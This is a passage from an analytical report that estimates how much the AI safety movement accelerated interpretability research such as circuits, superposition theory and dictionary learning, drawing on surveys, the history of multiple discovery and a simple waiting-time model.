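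Most respondents agreed that NLP would still have progressed since 2019 without interpretability findings, but more slowly. Those who worked on interpretability rated its importance lower than outsiders did. Respondents were asked about NLP as a whole without any interpretability research, including academic work, so their answers can't be used to estimate what the newcomers contributed.

The remaining argument for "soon" is that companies had their own reasons to understand their models. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), mentions several unrelated to catastrophe. Lenders must by law explain mortgage decisions, which keeps opaque models out of that business. Biologists want to know what a model has learned when it predicts protein sequences. Anthropic hopes to sell interpretability to industries that will pay for explanations. Researchers at Google also studied BERT's internals,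 and researchers at Qualcomm studied outlier dimensions, both without a safety motive.

These motives are real, but they mostly lead to work that doesn't require an inventory of everything a model represents. A lender needs a reason for one decision, and a chip company wants a model to run in less memory. In the survey by Mosbach and colleagues, 31% of respondents thought interpretability was not important for the engineering of large language models, the worst result among the five areas the survey asked about. Amodei also urges Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, which he would have little need to do if customers were already paying for it.

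In a 2026 online discussion about whether the AI safety movement had changed anything, one sceptic argued that AI companies would have funded interpretability regardless, because customers don't want a black box. Someone replied with a rough count of citations to each company's recent papers. Anthropic and Google DeepMind were ahead of OpenAI, and all three were far ahead of everyone else. Since all these companies have customers, demand for explanations can't fully explain the gaps, but differences in research budgets could produce the same pattern as concern for safety. Another participant conceded that some of the movement's achievements would have happened eventually and said that getting them earlier was still better, but didn't estimate how much earlier they came.

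### What the complaints about reinvention prove

Academics have publicly complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering old results, and Saphra and Wiegreffe collected examples. Jacob Andreas, whose work includes the 2020 method for describing neurons with logical formulas, joked in 2023 that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Artzi said the ability described in another result was probably not new, and pointed to a 2014 paper. Ravfogel, one of the researchers behind amnesic probing, noted that someone had already published a result the newcomers were presenting. Davidson found it exciting and concerning to watch them rediscover that representations can form curved shapes. Belinkov made a similar complaint about steering, and Saxon thought a whole contingent of people studying language models did not seriously engage with the ACL literature.

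These complaints are good evidence that academics did not need outsiders to invent the ideas the complaints name. An outsider who reinvents probing in 2023, for example, is repeating work academics had already done. But when Saphra and Wiegreffe say what a complaint is about, the subject is something like probing, steering or the geometry of word vectors, all of which academics had studied for years. None of those complaints is about induction heads or the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition*, so they are little evidence of when academics would have done work like this.

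Some apparent reinvention was not independent either. When Casper criticised the safety community's insularity in 2023, a reader suggested that causal scrubbing might duplicate the work of Geiger, Potts and their colleague Thomas Icard on causal abstraction. A member of the causal scrubbing team replied that the team already knew that work when it wrote its post, thought the two were importantly different, and had forgotten to cite it. The team was therefore partly building on the academic work, which is slight evidence that academics sped up the newcomers, as well as the reverse.

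Casper argued more broadly that isolation wasted effort. He had often heard safety researchers advise junior colleagues to start projects and not worry much about the literature. In an interpretability survey he had co-written the year before, only four of the 21 sections on methods drew substantially on the safety community's work, and just one was about circuits. If he was right, interpretability would have lost less without the newcomers than their output suggests, since part of that output repeated existing work.

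A reader who disagreed with Casper defended reinvention, arguing that people don't see all the consequences of what they already know, so restating an old idea in new terms can act as a shortcut. Casper accepted that this can happen, but thought reinvention had done harm in the case of superposition. The history of superposition supports the reader, since dictionary learning caught on only after *Toy Models of Superposition*. It is harder to find a comparable benefit from reinventing probes.

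### Reasons to expect it late

Academics did not pursue some of their best ideas. Apparently no academic work built on the BERT dictionary before Conjecture's report, though that gap is too short to prove much. The gap after Arora's paper on word senses is harder to excuse, since for almost six years no academic published a theory of superposition inside a network layer. Academics adopted causal interventions much faster, probably because they fixed a flaw in probes that everyone in the field knew about.

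In the survey by Mosbach and colleagues, 25% of those who answered a question about what interpretability research lacked mentioned a big picture or a unified understanding. One respondent wanted the field to focus on "climbing the right hill towards a higher level understanding" instead of on interesting individual behaviours. Amodei describes the same gap. He credits Arora's team with the basic idea of superposition and says people had tried to explain neural networks for nearly as long as the networks had existed, but he thinks Olah was unusual in seriously setting out to understand everything a network does. Amodei founded a company with Olah, so he is hardly neutral, but the survey makes his account more believable.

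The argument that NLP researchers were asking about language and not about the network was truer in 2019 than in 2021. By 2021, Vig's team had studied gender bias, and Geva's team had examined feed-forward neurons without starting from a grammatical category. By 2024, 72% of the survey's respondents considered interpretability very important for work on bias, and 63% for work on reasoning. Questions like these would have led academics to study the models' internals more closely whether or not anyone worried about AI risk. However, they lead more naturally to circuits than to dictionaries of features. Someone who wants to remove gender bias needs to find the components that carry gender and how they interact, but doesn't particularly need the few million other features.

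Lack of computing power is a poor explanation for the missing ideas, since training the BERT dictionary and the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* took little compute. Amodei agrees that many parts of interpretability don't need huge resources, although dictionaries with millions of directions do.

Lack of access to the weights of closed models is a more serious obstacle, though open models reduce it. In 2024 EleutherAI announced sparse autoencoders for every layer of the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, and planned to do the same for the 70-billion version. An outside group could therefore apply the method to a good current model, once one group had developed the method and another had released the model. Whether such a model counts as frontier depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones at the time.

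The last possible explanation is peer review. Anthropic's studies are long web essays full of preliminary observations, and are hard to imagine as eight-page conference papers. One person who had talked to experienced academics reported that many considered reverse-engineering a network too ambitious, and that the pressure to publish regularly pushed them towards safer projects. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that ACL's old rules on preprints discouraged the newcomers from submitting there. Amodei was concerned by reports that ICML, a large machine learning conference, had rejected a popular workshop on mechanistic interpretability on what looked like a pretext. He didn't claim to know whether the reports were true.

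However, ACL accepted interpretability papers at an above-average rate in the track's first year. This is decent evidence that reviewers did not dislike the subject, but it doesn't show how many long projects researchers never started because they had nowhere to publish them. The venues have become more welcoming since. ACL's *Main Conference* page names "Explainability of NLP Models" as the special theme for 2026, and BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* for the same year has a special track for reproducing established results. By then both venues had coexisted with safety-motivated mechanistic interpretability for years, so these changes are weak evidence of what they would have done without it. Publishing habits probably slowed exploratory work by a year or two but are unlikely to have stopped it, since academics can also post long essays online.

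### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas argued that when existing knowledge and tools make a discovery possible, it matters less which individual makes it. In 1961 Robert Merton went further. He thought multiple discovery was the normal pattern in science, and that many discoveries credited to one person only look like exceptions because others working on the same problem stopped when they heard it had been solved.

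Interpretability researchers have also reached similar results at about the same time. Vig's and Geiger's teams both published activation swaps in April 2020. The logit lens and Geva's projection of neurons onto the vocabulary came four months apart. Amodei writes that Anthropic found sparse autoencoders useful "in parallel with others", but the others had read *Toy Models of Superposition* and were trying to solve the problem it posed. The sparse autoencoder case suggests that the solution came quickly once someone had stated the problem.

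A list of multiple discoveries leaves out discoveries made only once, so it can't show how common multiple discoveries are. In 1963, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. On average, about 264 apples will have two or more hands on them, 368 will have one, and 368 will have none. More than a third of the apples can therefore stay on the tree even when many others are grabbed by more than one person.

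Academic arrival looks earlier when the discovery is defined more loosely. The dictionaries for BERT and Claude 3 Sonnet are the same idea if the idea is to write activations as sums of a few directions, but not if it also includes having more directions than dimensions and testing what each one does.

### Estimating the wait

Price's apples suggest a simple model. Suppose the remaining researchers produce a given result at an average rate of $r$ a year, that this rate never changes, and that each paper is independent of the others. The chance that nobody has produced the result after $t$ years is

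$$P(\text{no result by } t) = e^{-rt}$$

and the expected wait is $1/r$.

Academics published one paper applying dictionary learning to transformers in the roughly 3.2 years between Google's publication of BERT in October 2018 and the end of the independent period in December 2021. That makes $r$ about 0.31 a year and the expected wait 3.2 years. Counting from December 2021, the next paper would be expected in early 2025, a little over two years after Conjecture's report. The chance of it appearing is 27% within the first year and reaches 50% after 2.2 years.

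A single paper gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. At a true rate of 1.7 papers a year, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at most one in a period this short. At 0.008 a year, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing at least one. The 95% interval for the expected wait therefore runs from about seven months to 126 years.

The table repeats the calculation for other results, using counts from the precedents already described. The calculations are this report's own. Where the count is zero, the data give only a one-sided 95% lower limit, not an estimate.

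| Academic result | Papers or groups | Years observed | Expected wait | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal interventions on transformers | 3 | 3.2 | 1.1 years | 4 months to 5 years |
| Dictionary learning on transformers | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 years | 7 months to 126 years |
| Dictionary learning on any language vectors | 5 | 7 | 1.4 years | 7 months to 4 years |
| One head's output traced into another in a trained transformer | 0 | 3.2 | no estimate | at least 1.1 years |
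| Theory of superposition in a network layer | 0 | 5.9 | no estimate | at least 2 years |

Describing the second result more loosely, as in the third row, cuts the expected wait by more than half, so the estimate depends on what counts as the same discovery.

The model is most useful for the research-programme stage, which requires three separate groups to publish within about two years. At 0.31 papers a year, each from a new group, the chance that two more groups follow the first in that time is only 13%. If the rate doubles, the chance rises to 36%. A modest change in the number of interested researchers can therefore greatly affect whether an idea catches on, which fits Saphra and Wiegreffe's emphasis on popularity.

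Both of the model's assumptions are false. The rate was not constant, because the field was growing and new models attract new work. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, would have led many more academics to study language models with or without a safety movement. This is a reason to expect shorter waits than the table gives.

The papers were not independent either. All three groups in the first row published between April and June 2020, after a year and a half with no such papers, so they were probably responding to the same dissatisfaction with probes. In the third row, the 2019 and 2021 papers share two authors, Chen and Olshausen. If those two had worked on something else, there might have been no dictionary for BERT. A good paper can also prompt more work like it, or persuade others that the job is done.

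Results depend on one another in the same way. If the theory of superposition had come later, the dictionaries probably would have too, and a separate rate for each result leaves out this dependence.

### Delays by idea, stage and removal

The ranges below are this report's own judgement, not figures from a source. Each range is how many years later a result would have come, and is meant to contain the right answer about two times in three. The last three columns give the delay if there had been no safety grants, then if there had also been no outsiders who took up interpretability because of AI risk, and then if there had also been no safety-motivated company teams.

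| Result and stage | Actually reached | No safety grants | No safety entrants | No safety teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal interventions: stated, shown and taken up | 2020 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Circuits: shown on a real transformer | November 2022 | 0–1 | 0–1 | ½–3 |
| Circuits: research programme | 2023–24 | 0–1 | ½–2 | 2–6 |
| Circuits: near the frontier | March 2025 | 0–½ | 0–1 | 3 to never |
| Superposition theory: stated | September 2022 | 0 | 0 | 2–10 |
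| Dictionary learning: shown on a real transformer | March 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dictionary learning: research programme | March 2024 | 0–1 | 0–1½ | 3–8 |
| Dictionary learning: near the frontier | May 2024 | 0–½ | 0–1 | 3 to never |

Causal interventions need no estimate, because academics had finished before the newcomers began. The same goes for the first dictionary on a transformer.

The first real example of a circuit in a transformer came mostly from Redwood, which was funded by donations from people worried about AI risk. Without the grants or the entrants, it might have come up to a year later, but not much more, since Anthropic already had the mathematics and was studying induction heads in larger models. Without Anthropic as well, academics would still have had patching, Geva's account of feed-forward layers and several studies of single heads. In April 2023 Geva and colleagues traced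 how a model recalls a fact through feed-forward layers and then attention heads. They had read the newcomers' work by then, but the study followed naturally from their own earlier papers. The low estimate of half a year is based on that study, while the high estimate of three years allows for the possibility that nobody would have thought of following one head into the next.

A research programme on circuits needs people more than it needs any single insight. Without the entrants, the company teams and a few academic groups could have formed one at most about two years later than it actually formed. Without the company teams as well, it would have depended on academics who already had other questions to work on. Given the growth of the ACL track and the arrival of ChatGPT, six years is a reasonable upper estimate for the delay.

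The estimate for the theory of superposition is the most uncertain. Anthropic's own staff wrote most of *Toy Models of Superposition*, so removing grants or entrants to the field would not change when it appeared. If the team had never existed, someone else would have had to combine Arora's work on word senses with compressed sensing, both already public, and apply the result to a network layer. Wattenberg and Viégas had also seen neurons whose apparent meanings were misleading at Google in 2021, and could well have investigated the cause. The theory could have taken as little as two years to arrive, but academics had already gone almost six years without developing it, and a wait of ten would not be surprising.

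Dictionary learning as a research programme would have survived the loss of the entrants fairly well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published on sparse autoencoders by the summer of 2024, only a few months after the actual date in the table. There would still have been some delay, because Saphra and Wiegreffe describe most of that work as a response to Anthropic's 2023 results, and Anthropic's team credited Conjecture with the focus on autoencoders. If the teams disappear as well, the programme could form in two ways. Academics could arrive at the theory first and then look for dictionaries, as the newcomers did, or the older interest in sparse codes could eventually produce three groups at about the same time. That interest had not died out, since Saphra and Wiegreffe's list of NLP papers on sparse encodings continues through 2022 and 2023. At the rates estimated above, either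 route would probably take several years.

For models near the frontier, the delay depends more on companies than on ideas. In the first two versions of history, the teams at Anthropic and OpenAI still have their models and computers, so little changes. In the third, academics would still need somebody else's weights, even with a perfect method. The three-year estimate assumes that companies keep releasing strong open models and that public computing projects such as Bau's expand. The "never" estimate applies to models whose makers keep the weights private and have no internal team that wants to study them.

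These ranges cover academic machine learning as well as NLP. Olshausen came from neuroscience, Arora from theoretical computer science and Bau from research on image models. For researchers who publish only at ACL venues, the upper half of each range in the last column is more likely.
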